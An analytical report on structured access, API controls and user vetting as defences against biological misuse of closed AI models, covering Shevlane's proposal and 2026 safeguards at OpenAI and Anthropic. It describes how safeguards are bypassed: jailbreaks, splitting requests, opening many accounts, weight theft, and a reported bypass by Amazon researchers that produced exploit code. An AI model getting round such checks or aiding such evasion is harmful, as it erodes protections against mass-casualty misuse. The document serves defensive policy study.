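# Structured access and API controls as protection against biological misuse of closed AI models

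## What structured access is and why Shevlane proposed it

Structured access is a way of sharing an AI model in which the developer keeps the model and people use it through a service the developer controls. Toby Shevlane, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, set out the idea in a January 2022 paper called *Structured Access*. Leading AI companies now rely on it to limit the help their most capable models could give to someone planning a biological attack. They also train those models to refuse dangerous requests, which raises the question of what control over the service adds.

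A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service or a partner's. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. People usually reach a closed model through an API (application programming interface), which lets them and their software send requests to a model running on someone else's machines.

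Refusal training makes the model itself decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A safety classifier is a separate automated check that flags or blocks risky requests and answers. The model's host runs it outside the weights. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that a model can comply with requests that its full set of safeguards would block. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested versions of OpenAI's flagship model before its release in November 2026. With the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. Versions with the full production safeguards always refused. After SecureBio reported this difference, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test.

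Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task compared with the other resources available. Researchers measure it by comparing the performance of a group given the model with that of a group without it, a method that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes as increasingly influential in decisions about release. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) discusses an early exercise that lacked a comparison group. Students without scientific training used language models to gather information about pandemic pathogens, but no second group searched for the same information on the internet, so the exercise could not show how much the models had added.

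### Information or tool

AI researchers have traditionally shared models much as they share papers, uploading the code and weights so that anyone can copy them, check the results and build on them. In 2019, OpenAI worried that its language model GPT-2 would help people mass-produce fake text, but it stayed close to this practice, publishing small versions first and larger ones later. Shevlane thought this approach was crude. A smaller GPT-2 is worse at nearly everything, including harmless uses, so holding back the large one doesn't separate good uses from bad.

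In *The Artefacts of Intelligence* (2023), the doctoral thesis in which he develops the paper's argument, Shevlane argues that the problem comes from treating a model purely as information. People can often release the harmless part of a set of facts and withhold the rest. For example, a sniffer dog tells the police whether a bag contains drugs without revealing what else is in it. A model has no such harmless part to release, because the same weights produce both the useful answers and the dangerous ones.

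His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft built on the design of GPT-2. Microsoft worried that the chatbot would produce offensive text, so it published most of the model but left out the code needed to generate text. Some users could therefore get nothing out of the model, while others found substitute code online and could use all of it, including to produce offensive text. Shevlane allowed that people willing to make the effort might on average be more responsible, but that is a weak basis for a safeguard. He saw the same problem with "how-to" knowledge in general, because a person either knows too little to use a technology or knows enough to use it for any purpose.

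A model is also a tool, and people can use a tool without owning it. If the developer runs the model and users send it requests, the developer can decide whether to allow a particular use by a particular customer, instead of making one decision about the whole model. Shevlane calls this "risk disaggregation", and he observed that it changes which risks developers consider. OpenAI's discussion of GPT-2 had centred on large volumes of fake text. Its rules for GPT-3 covered medical diagnosis, the political classification of tweets and the extraction of personal information, because the company could now control each of these uses.

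### Two kinds of control

The 2022 paper divides the developer's task into use controls, which limit what people do with the system, and modification and reproduction controls, which keep people from escaping those limits by altering or copying the system.

Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to selected customers in June 2020. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the model: the revenue would pay for its research, the model was too large and costly for most people to run, and the company could respond to misuse after release. Only the last reason is about safety, and the first would have favored an API even without the safety concern.

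OpenAI controlled how GPT-3 was used through both procedures and software. It approved customers and uses, and developers who wanted to build a product on GPT-3 had to pass a review before launch. The review covered how open-ended the product was, who would use it and what the developer planned to do about misuse. Staff sometimes asked for changes, such as requiring users to log in. By March 2021 GPT-3 was generating about 4.5 billion words a day, far more than people could read, so OpenAI built classifiers to detect particular kinds of misuse, including political propaganda. It also capped each customer's usage.

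Shevlane's paper already described much of what companies now do to prevent biological misuse. It named tiered access (different users get different capabilities), monitoring, rate limits on requests, and revocation of a user's access. Shevlane also cited a precedent from companies that make synthetic DNA to order, which screen orders for dangerous sequences. He wrote as though this screening were mandatory, but Sandbrink reported a year later that industry leaders were doing it voluntarily and asking governments for a mandatory baseline. The precedent therefore shows that suppliers can check what customers ask for, but also that such checks may cover only the suppliers who choose to make them.

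None of these use controls does much once a developer has released the model itself. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, point to early versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator whose safety filter users could disable with trivial effort. Language models have the same weakness. According to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), people who hold a model's weights can often undo protections added late in training at little cost, and can often remove safety classifiers too, though the effort varies. Refusal training is stored in the weights and lasts only as long as users cannot alter them, so even a closed model's refusal training depends on structured access.

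Shevlane allowed for software that runs on the customer's own machine with parts of it locked, but he preferred cloud hosting because such locks are weaker. His thesis uses Amazon's Kindle to show why. Amazon once deleted copies of *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' e-readers after finding that it had no right to sell them. It could do so because its own software ran on the devices, but a determined reader could have stripped the protection and saved the book elsewhere. Users of a hosted model have no file to save, and the developer can end their access. Someone could still steal the weights or train an imitation on the model's outputs, which is one reason OpenAI limited how much detail about GPT-3's predictions each user could see.

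Hosting also makes release reversible. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's summary of the paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), presents this as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that by the time a technology's effects are clear, it is usually too late to undo them. A developer who hosts the model can watch how people use it and then narrow or withdraw access. In 2021 OpenAI's monitoring found that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children, a use OpenAI had not foreseen. OpenAI had the game's makers add a filter, but players complained that it also caught harmless phrases like "8-year-old laptop".

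His thesis also describes a misuse that the API did not prevent. In 2020 Liam Porr, an undergraduate at Berkeley, filled a blog with self-help posts written by GPT-3, and one of them reached the top of the forum Hacker News. Porr had no account and got the text through a PhD student who did. OpenAI did not intervene, and Porr stopped on his own after a couple of weeks. The text of the posts did not reveal the misuse, because the deception lay in where they appeared and in the lack of a label saying that GPT-3 wrote them. The problem is worse in biology, where a vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask the same question word for word. A filter that checks only the text cannot tell them apart, which is the main argument for also checking who is asking.

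Shevlane compared hosting a model with publishing it, and he makes a strong case that a developer who wants any safeguard to last should keep the weights private. Whether further controls on a hosted model stop much that refusal training lets through is a separate, empirical question. The paper came out ten months before ChatGPT and did not test it.

### How the idea reached biology

The early debate was mostly about propaganda. OpenAI's 2020 announcement listed harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns) as grounds for cutting off access, and did not mention biology. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) discussed API restrictions only as a defence against disinformation. It said the restrictions work only while no openly released model is as good and as easy to use, a condition that also applies to biology.

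Others applied the idea to drug-discovery models. In 2022, researchers showed that one such model could be used to design toxic molecules. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that they proposed waiting lists, so that users' credentials could be checked, and an API that would restrict which molecules the system returned. Anderljung and Hazell discussed the same case and explicitly linked it to Shevlane's proposal. Under their scheme, the API would withhold compounds above a set level of toxicity, researchers working on countermeasures could get approval to bypass the filter, and the host would keep a log of outputs that could help the police before or after an attack. They accepted that some people would train their own model to avoid these controls, but thought it would still be useful to reduce the number who could do harm.

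Their paper also explains more exactly than Shevlane's why a host is well placed to do this. Every restriction blocks some legitimate use along with the misuse. They score a restriction by its "targetedness", which has two parts multiplied together:

- the rate at which it correctly catches misuse, divided by the rate at which it wrongly flags legitimate use;
- how far it reduces the harm of the misuse it affects, divided by how far it reduces the value of the legitimate use it affects.

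A filter that judges one answer at a time tends to do badly on the first part. A host can follow an account across many answers and investigate only the users whose pattern looks suspicious. It can also keep its detection methods secret, which is hard to do with a filter shipped to every user.

The discussion of structured access for language models extended to biology in 2023. Sandbrink distinguished the risks of language models from those of biological design tools, which are specialised models trained on biological data, for example to design proteins. He expected language models mainly to make existing capabilities available to more people, and design tools to increase the worst harm an expert could do. He called for a wide discussion of whether powerful laboratory assistants and design tools should require users to authenticate themselves, but did not recommend that they should. *An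 Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) went further and recommended structured access through cloud services, with customers screened beforehand.

Structured access suits large language models much better than biological design tools. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) listed it among the seven most promising of 25 measures for design tools, but gave good reasons to doubt that it would be widely adopted. Many small academic groups build these tools, and they usually publish them. The tools are also cheap to train. The paper estimated that training RoseTTAFold, a well-known protein-folding model, cost about $10,000, compared with a reported $63 million for GPT-4. An API restricts access effectively only if few people can build a comparable model themselves, and in 2023 that was far truer of large language models.

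By 2026 the terminology was established. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lists restricted access and prompt screening among the safeguards that developers have tried. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes putting all the most capable systems behind hosted interfaces or structured access agreements, with identity checks, logging and revocation. OpenAI limits the academic plan for its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to eligible labs.

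### Who gets to decide

An obvious objection to structured access is that it gives a great deal of power to the companies that own the models. They decide who may use a powerful technology and for what, and they can change their minds. Shevlane concedes that in a sense the charge is "spot on", because an API protects against misuse only to the extent that the developer can control what people do. Sandbrink shared this concern, warning that exclusive access for some could harden social inequality.

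Shevlane first replies that an API gives governments something to regulate. He tested this on the draft of the EU's AI Act, which placed duties on the "provider" of a system. If a research group publishes a model and a company builds a product on it, neither is clearly responsible for duties that cover the system's whole life, because the group didn't put the system into service and the company didn't train the model. If the group instead offers the model through an API, it can allow only researchers to use it or take on the duties itself. An API also makes enforcement easier, because a regulator can check one host instead of thousands of separate products.

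His second reply is that the developer does not have to write the rules. The GovAI summary suggests letting a trusted, neutral third party decide which uses are permitted, possibly followed by government regulation. It also proposes that developers give outside researchers deeper access to their models through special logins, earlier versions saved during training, and remote analyses in which researchers submit code and receive only the results.

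The third reply concerns the word "democratization", which in the AI industry usually means that more people can use the technology. It can also mean that people decide together how a technology may be used. Open release makes that harder, because no one can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Shevlane thinks only the second meaning deserves the name. He adds that the democratic oversight of APIs he has in mind does not yet exist.

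*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out the model access, information and time that outside evaluators need. It links these to the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give evaluators adequate resources. This is close to what Shevlane asked for, and it was easier to write because there are identifiable companies to bind.

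Other events of 2026 give less support to the regulation argument. In April Anthropic restricted a model called Mythos to selected organisations because it could find and exploit software flaws. The concern was cyberattacks, but the same arrangement is now used for biology. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objected that such restrictions concentrate power over AI in a few Silicon Valley companies and draw attention away from strengthening defences. The US government did then use the control that closed models make possible, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes it reasserting control through economic coercion and makes little mention of regulation. The policy writer Anton Leicht suggests that security agencies may have their own reasons for wanting restricted access to become the rule, such as seeing newly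 discovered software flaws before anyone else.

Shevlane was right that an API makes government control possible. He said less about what kind of control it would be, and an official acting without published rules can use it as easily as a legislature acting under them. The reply about democracy has a further gap, because even a well-run collective decision in Washington gives no say to a biologist in Nairobi or Jakarta. ORF Middle East, another think tank, argues that access to the best models has become a question of sovereignty for countries that do not make them.

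There is also a case for leaving decisions with the developers, a position that *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) calls "frontier-provider sovereignty." The argument is that the companies know most about what their models can do and can act before a dangerous capability spreads. The paper finds the clearest public statement of this position in a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but Amodei also calls for testing and auditing that can block or reverse a release.

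The centralisation objection to having any controls is probably weakest in biology, because a pandemic would reach people who had no say in who used the model. It is still just as strong an objection to letting the company that sells access decide alone who qualifies for it. Of Shevlane's replies, the proposal for a neutral third party addresses this problem most directly, but he developed it least.

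## The case that API controls protect more than refusal training alone

With refusal training alone, the same model that would write the dangerous answer also determines whether to refuse, so an attacker has to defeat only one system. A host that serves the model through an API can also run a separate classifier over the conversation, pass the request to a weaker model, review the account's other requests, and close the account. The case for API controls is that an attacker must then get past all of these, probably many times, without giving the host a reason to investigate.

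Anthropic offers the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general release on June 9, 2026, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, is available only to vetted partners. Both have the same weights and therefore the same refusal training, so they differ only in their API controls. In its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Anthropic judged that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons. The company was willing to release the model to the public only with extra safeguards around it.

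### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone asks Fable 5 for help with a dual-use virology problem, meaning one that could serve either a vaccine project or a weapon.

A model's training may lead it to refuse harmful requests. This protection takes few resources, but it changes from one version to the next, and not always for the better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the September successors, reports that the new model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It also accepted claims of authorisation that it could not check somewhat more readily than Opus 5, a weaker Claude model. These tests covered many kinds of misuse, but an attacker who pretends to be a vaccine researcher relies on the model accepting such claims. Anthropic put the same biological safeguards around Fable 5.1 as around Fable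 5, so a classifier would still screen a harmful biological request that the model failed to refuse.

Fable 5's classifiers check the request, the answer and anything else the model reads, such as files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Anthropic writes rules for what a classifier should block and allow, builds training examples from the rules, and trains the classifier on those examples.

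Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. Anthropic said it went wider with Fable 5 because it was worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with risky research, and because models had become better at real scientific work. At launch, the classifiers therefore caught almost every biology question. This made their task easier, because recognising that a question concerns virology is much simpler than judging the asker's intent, and a false cover story doesn't change the topic. Anthropic narrowed the classifier in August, cutting biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing, but *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger it.

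Blocking some harmless requests along with the dangerous ones has another benefit, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains for the company's cybersecurity classifiers. Many jailbreaks are narrow and get a user only slightly past the point where blocking starts. If the requests just past that point are harmless, the user's effort yields only a harmless answer. The biology classifiers have the same "safety margin", though the August update made it smaller.

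When a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, the request goes to a weaker model, originally Opus 4.8 and now Opus 5, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. (Software developers using the API get a block instead unless they turn fallback on.) Opus has its own safeguards, and someone who gets past those too gets only the help that Opus can give. With refusal training alone, someone who gets past the refusals can use the model's full ability. But fallback withholds only the ability that Fable 5 has beyond Opus, and moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 presumably raised the level of help that a flagged user can still get.

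None of this catches someone who splits a project into pieces that each look innocent. Catching that requires a record of many conversations. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including from business customers and through other companies' platforms, partly to find attacks spread across many requests. To disrupt coordinated attacks, it also charges for biology requests that its classifiers block before the model has answered. At the launch price of $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a 1,000-token request costs one cent, so the charge can matter only to someone sending an enormous number of requests.

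The host can also act against the account itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that accounts reaching a set level of biological risk may go to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, to human reviewers. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for vetted access, restrict biological capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. Companies that build products on the API can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI cut off one person instead of the whole product.

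OpenAI arranges its earlier layers differently from Anthropic. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model trained to reason about safety rules then assesses whether an answer is too risky to show. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the main model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests a harmful answer is coming, the text stops appearing until a second check clears it. This arrangement lets through more ordinary biology than Fable 5's launch classifier did, but it also depends on harder judgements.

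OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This combines refusal training with API controls, because the model learns the stricter boundary in training and OpenAI chooses which users it applies to.

### What a second layer is worth

The benefit of adding a classifier to refusal training depends partly on how often both fail on the same requests. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker gets past refusal training on 40% of attempts and the classifier misses 10% of all attempts. If the failures are independent, 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% of attempts get past both. If the model also answers every request the classifier misses, 10% get past both, which is still only a quarter of the attacker's success rate against refusal training alone.

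OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", which means aiming for a figure closer to 4% than to 10%. Separate training can't guarantee this, because a request that closely resembles ordinary research might get past both.

The number of attempts matters as much as the failure rate. The table gives the chance of at least one success in the invented example, assuming independent attempts.

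| Attempts | Refusal training alone (40%) | Both layers, independent failures (4%) | Both layers, overlapping failures (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (one account, then a ban) | 78% | 12% | 27% |
| 30 (ten accounts, three attempts each) | over 99% | 71% | 96% |
| 50 (no ban) | over 99% | 87% | over 99% |

Without a ban, a patient attacker will probably get through even when the layers fail independently. A ban after three attempts cuts the chance of success from 87% to 12%, but an attacker with ten accounts has a 71% chance. The ban's effectiveness therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account, which is one reason companies are interested in checking identity.

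OpenAI assumes in its threat model that someone pursuing a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help across several steps, so it worries less about a single answer getting past one layer. If the attacker in the example needs five answers, getting them would take 12 or 13 attempts on average against refusal training alone, and 125 against both layers if the layers fail independently. At three attempts per account, 125 attempts would require about 42 accounts.

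The arithmetic no longer holds if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many different requests. Later requests may then succeed almost every time until the host notices. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them so slow and difficult to find that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale, so the protection depends on monitoring as well as on the classifier.

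### What the tests isolate

The cleanest evidence comes from changing only the controls around a model, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. With its classifiers off, the early version failed to refuse, whereas earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused more under the same condition. Only the production safeguards compensated for this until OpenAI sent updated versions on November 6, eleven days before release.

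This is good evidence that outside controls can catch a failure of refusal training that the developer has not noticed. But it comes from one task, and once OpenAI had corrected the model's refusals, the classifiers no longer added measurable protection on that task.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests allow a similar comparison. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tasks such as developing software exploits. Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with its classifiers set to block, made no progress on the company's tests of offensive tasks. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers, so the result shows that they covered the subject, but not how well they would resist an attacker.

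OpenAI's jailbreak tests measured refusal training without the production safeguards. Attacking models wrote a fixed set of prompts designed to get harmful answers out of GPT models, and OpenAI counted how often each model refused. On high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 97.3%. The comparison disadvantages the older model because the attackers designed the prompts to beat earlier models. The test of the newer model is a little fairer, since half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

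Refusal training has improved enormously, and a model that refuses 97% of hostile prompts leaves much less for a classifier to catch. But GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product, and prompts written to break its refusals nearly always succeeded, even though it handled 94% of severe requests safely in OpenAI's main biology refusal test. Protection against those prompts had to come from something other than refusal training. The improvement is also uneven across OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Luna, which is cheaper and faster, refused 73.8% of the same high-risk prompts.

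Tests of complete systems are closer to what an attacker would face, but they don't show how much each layer of protection contributes. SecureBio's BioTIER test mixes harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. OpenAI had changed both the model and some of its classifiers between the two versions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the best performers refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts by combining the model's refusals with safeguards around it, which is consistent with the case for layers.

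GPT-6 Astra answered about one in six of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, which shows that a full set of controls leaves gaps even before anyone looks for them. SecureBio has cautioned that such answers vary substantially in risk, so they weren't necessarily all dangerous.

Attempts to break complete systems have mostly failed, but much of the published detail concerns cybersecurity. An outside bug bounty on Fable 5's cyber classifiers produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one in brief testing. OpenAI told four private firms which layer had blocked their attempts, an advantage ordinary users lack, but none found a jailbreak that met its criteria. The company's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with software exploits, and it added defences against them. I expect some of this strength to carry over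 to biology, but we can learn little about the mistakes of a virology classifier from one trained to recognise exploits.

All these tests also assume that the attacker uses the service. Anthropic thinks that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. A state that stole the weights would face only refusal training, which it could probably remove.

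### Taking the model back

Withdrawing a model altogether is the most drastic API control, and US government action led to an unplanned test of it in June 2026. The concern was cybersecurity rather than biology. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department placed both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls that required Anthropic to have a licence to supply them abroad or to foreign nationals inside the United States.

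Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone the same day. It had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it could not cut off only the people the order covered. The withdrawal was fast but imprecise, since American customers also lost access.

Over the following weeks, hosting also let Anthropic give every user of the service a new protection at once, whereas the owner of a downloaded model can ignore an update. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. The government allowed a set of US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

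It is doubtful that the withdrawal prevented any harm, since Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The episode also shows that a company able to withdraw a model may not be willing to do so. According to Axios' *Scoop*, an administration official said the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A company that suspected a biological attack but could not tell which users were involved would also have to choose between cutting off everyone and waiting, and it would have a strong commercial reason to wait.

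Part of the trouble in June was that there was no agreed way to rate the jailbreak. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they unlock, how many tasks they work for, and how easy they are to find and to turn into an attack. That would help with individual failures, but judging a whole set of safeguards is a larger problem. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 report from GovAI, finds no agreed method for doing so.

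GovAI's seven recommendations include shared benchmarks, standard reporting of how easily people can bypass safeguards and how well the model performs once they have, and separate results for each major way a company offers a model. Separate results matter for a case like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where one set of weights comes with very different protections. GovAI also finds that current evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and do not cover the whole system, including access controls and monitoring after release. An evaluation that tests only the model's answers does not measure how many attempts an attacker makes before a ban or how many accounts that person can open, and the result in the invented example depended heavily on both.

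## The case for checking who the user is

Checking identity makes bans harder to evade, but the main argument for it is that a vaccine researcher and an attacker can send the same request. Even a classifier that assessed the science perfectly could not tell which of them sent it, so the host needs information about the user.

In 2023, Moulange and colleagues listed know-your-customer (KYC) checks and structured access among measures for biological design tools. KYC checks verify who a user is and whether their stated purpose is legitimate, as banks must do for their customers. Two proposals from early 2026 describe who would do the checks and what should happen once a user has access.

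### Vouching, screening and monitoring

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) starts from the fact that software cannot yet reliably predict what a new protein will do. Comparing a sequence with those of known pathogens catches close relatives but misses designs that resemble nothing in the database, and predictions of toxicity or of the ability to cause disease aren't good enough to catch those designs. The paper therefore proposes a three-tier scheme in which the host of a design tool also checks whether it has grounds to trust the user.

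Tier I is institutional gatekeeping. A researcher applies through a university, company or government laboratory, which confirms the person's identity and role and vouches for the project. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts and requires more of them for riskier tools. A small protein model might require little of an institution, while a model that can design whole genomes might be open only to institutions with a proven record of oversight. Hosts would refuse anyone on a government sanctions list or with a conviction under bioweapons law.

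Tier II is output screening. The host compares each generated sequence with known pathogens and hazardous functions, then checks any match against the project the user declared. If a researcher developing influenza vaccines generates a sequence that resembles a viral protein, the system flags it, a reviewer sees that it fits the declared project, and the work continues. If a user who declared a project on mitochondrial genomes (the DNA of a cell's energy-producing parts) generates the same sequence, the mismatch triggers a more serious review. A filter based only on the sequence would have to treat both users alike.

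Tier III is behavioural monitoring. The host follows each user over time and looks for repeated flags, odd access patterns or a drift away from the stated research. Enough of these signals together prompt a review, and a human must approve any suspension. The home institution helps where it can, since it knows the researcher's wider work and the host doesn't.

These checks are modelled on anti-money-laundering rules. Banks verify their customers, turn away people on sanctions lists, and monitor transactions for suspicious patterns. A person reviews each alert and may well let the payment through. Identity checks and monitoring are both needed, because a check when the account is opened can't catch someone who turns to misuse later, and monitoring can't lead to a culprit if the host doesn't know who the account holder is.

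The comparison with banks is a sound model for the design, but weaker evidence that the design works. The paper cites the enormous volume of payments that still flow under these rules, which shows that customers can live with the checks, but it gives no figure for how much laundering the checks prevent. The law also requires banks to act, whereas Feldman and colleagues want hosts to begin voluntarily. The main penalty they propose is loss of access, for the user and eventually for an institution that keeps vouching for the wrong people. Hosts would share a list of those they had excluded, so that nobody on it could simply move to a competitor.

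The February preprint said the scheme "shifts governance from content inspection to user verification and monitoring". The journal version, which Feldman and colleagues published in April, describes it as "supplementing content inspection" and calls output screening "a necessary but insufficient safeguard". The tiers hardly changed between versions, and Tier II was always content inspection, so the later wording fits the scheme better. Anyone who cites the paper for the view that identity checks can replace classifiers is relying on a claim that Feldman and colleagues dropped.

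### How much checking a tool needs

*Know Your Scientist* largely leaves each host to decide what check to require. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, bases the required check on how dangerous the tool is and whether the user gets the model itself or only API access. It draws on interviews with tool developers, funders and biosecurity experts.

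| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

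To establish that a user is identifiable and legitimate, the host needs an automated check of an email address or phone number, plus some evidence of a relevant affiliation. To confirm that the user has a reason for access, the host might look at government identification or hold a video call, and check publications or conference records. To confirm a specific project, it would check documents such as a grant award, or call a colleague who knows the plans.

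Hosting a tool lowers the required user check by one level, a rule of thumb based on Shevlane's argument for structured access. Even the top level is less strict than the checks DNA-synthesis companies often run on customers who order sequences resembling a pathogen's. Those checks can include a biosafety officer's signature. Carter and Butchello accept the difference because a design tool supplies information, not physical material.

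Both proposals concern specialised tools and can't be applied in full to general language models. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this. They see little reason for someone who has no institution and does no advanced research to have a tool that could design a dangerous pathogen, whereas all kinds of people have good reasons to use a chatbot. Sending all of them through a university biosafety office would be absurd. NTI's scheme also gives each tool a single risk level, but a general model can help with school biology and advanced virology in the same conversation. And comparing sequences with a database can't assess written laboratory advice.

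The link between a declared purpose and later behaviour does carry over, as does matching the check to the capability. A company can leave its general service open, with classifiers covering the riskier biology, and ask for verification only from people who want those classifiers relaxed. The public version still needs classifiers and bans, because vetting people for relaxed access doesn't limit how many ordinary accounts an attacker can open.

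### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

By late 2026 both companies had built such upper tiers. OpenAI has two. One is for GPT-Rosalind, a version of its models with extra training for the life sciences. OpenAI first offered it in April to qualifying business customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026), and early customers included Amgen and Moderna. Since September, eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply. OpenAI also admits selected government bodies and developers of medical countermeasures, under a scheme announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

 

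Before granting access, OpenAI reviews whether an applicant has a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, sound governance and the means to control who uses it. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) calls the access arrangement "the primary safeguard". OpenAI trained this version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and switched off the automated monitors that block risky answers as the model writes them. The model still refuses requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. OpenAI also still looks for misuse afterwards, using classifiers, account-level signals and, in some cases, specialist reviewers, and it can narrow or revoke a customer's access.

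The extra training made the model only somewhat more capable. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 53% on finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5, the model it came from, but it did slightly worse on virology troubleshooting, for which it had no special training. The bigger change for a vetted customer is that the model is much less likely to refuse biology requests.

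OpenAI's second tier covers its mainline models. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks applicants for a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for their organisation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. Customers may use the service only for the activities in their approved application. The form doesn't specify which safeguards OpenAI relaxes. According to the help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, vetted institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks weaponisation requests and monitors use.

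Anthropic's tiers differ only in their safeguards. Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Life scientists apply for Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic admits vetted organisations. By default, Anthropic retains their traffic for 30 days too, for safety monitoring. Teams can also apply for adjusted safeguards if the public model's safeguards disrupt their work, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

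The product page doesn't list the checks that applicants face or the exact safeguards that approval removes. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that the plan in June was to give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards. In late August Anthropic said it was building the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. Until then, biologists who needed help with professional research had to use the weaker Opus models.

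### Who should write the rules

Each company currently decides whom to trust. OpenAI's terms for the mainline tier let it suspend a customer "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. A laboratory or an attacker rejected by one company can try another, which may apply a different standard.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls this a patchwork and proposes a national standard under which unverified users would not have access to advanced biological capabilities by default. SecureBio wants the rules in place before a model causes alarm, because the government improvised its response to Fable 5 in June and biological danger is harder to measure than a software exploit. It also wants the government to require independent biological testing of any model the government buys, and to give legal protection to developers who submit to testing and fix the problems it finds.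 SecureBio does this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its proposal does not specify who would decide that a model had crossed the threshold. Taken literally, the default would also rule out publishing the weights of such a model, since unverified users could download them.

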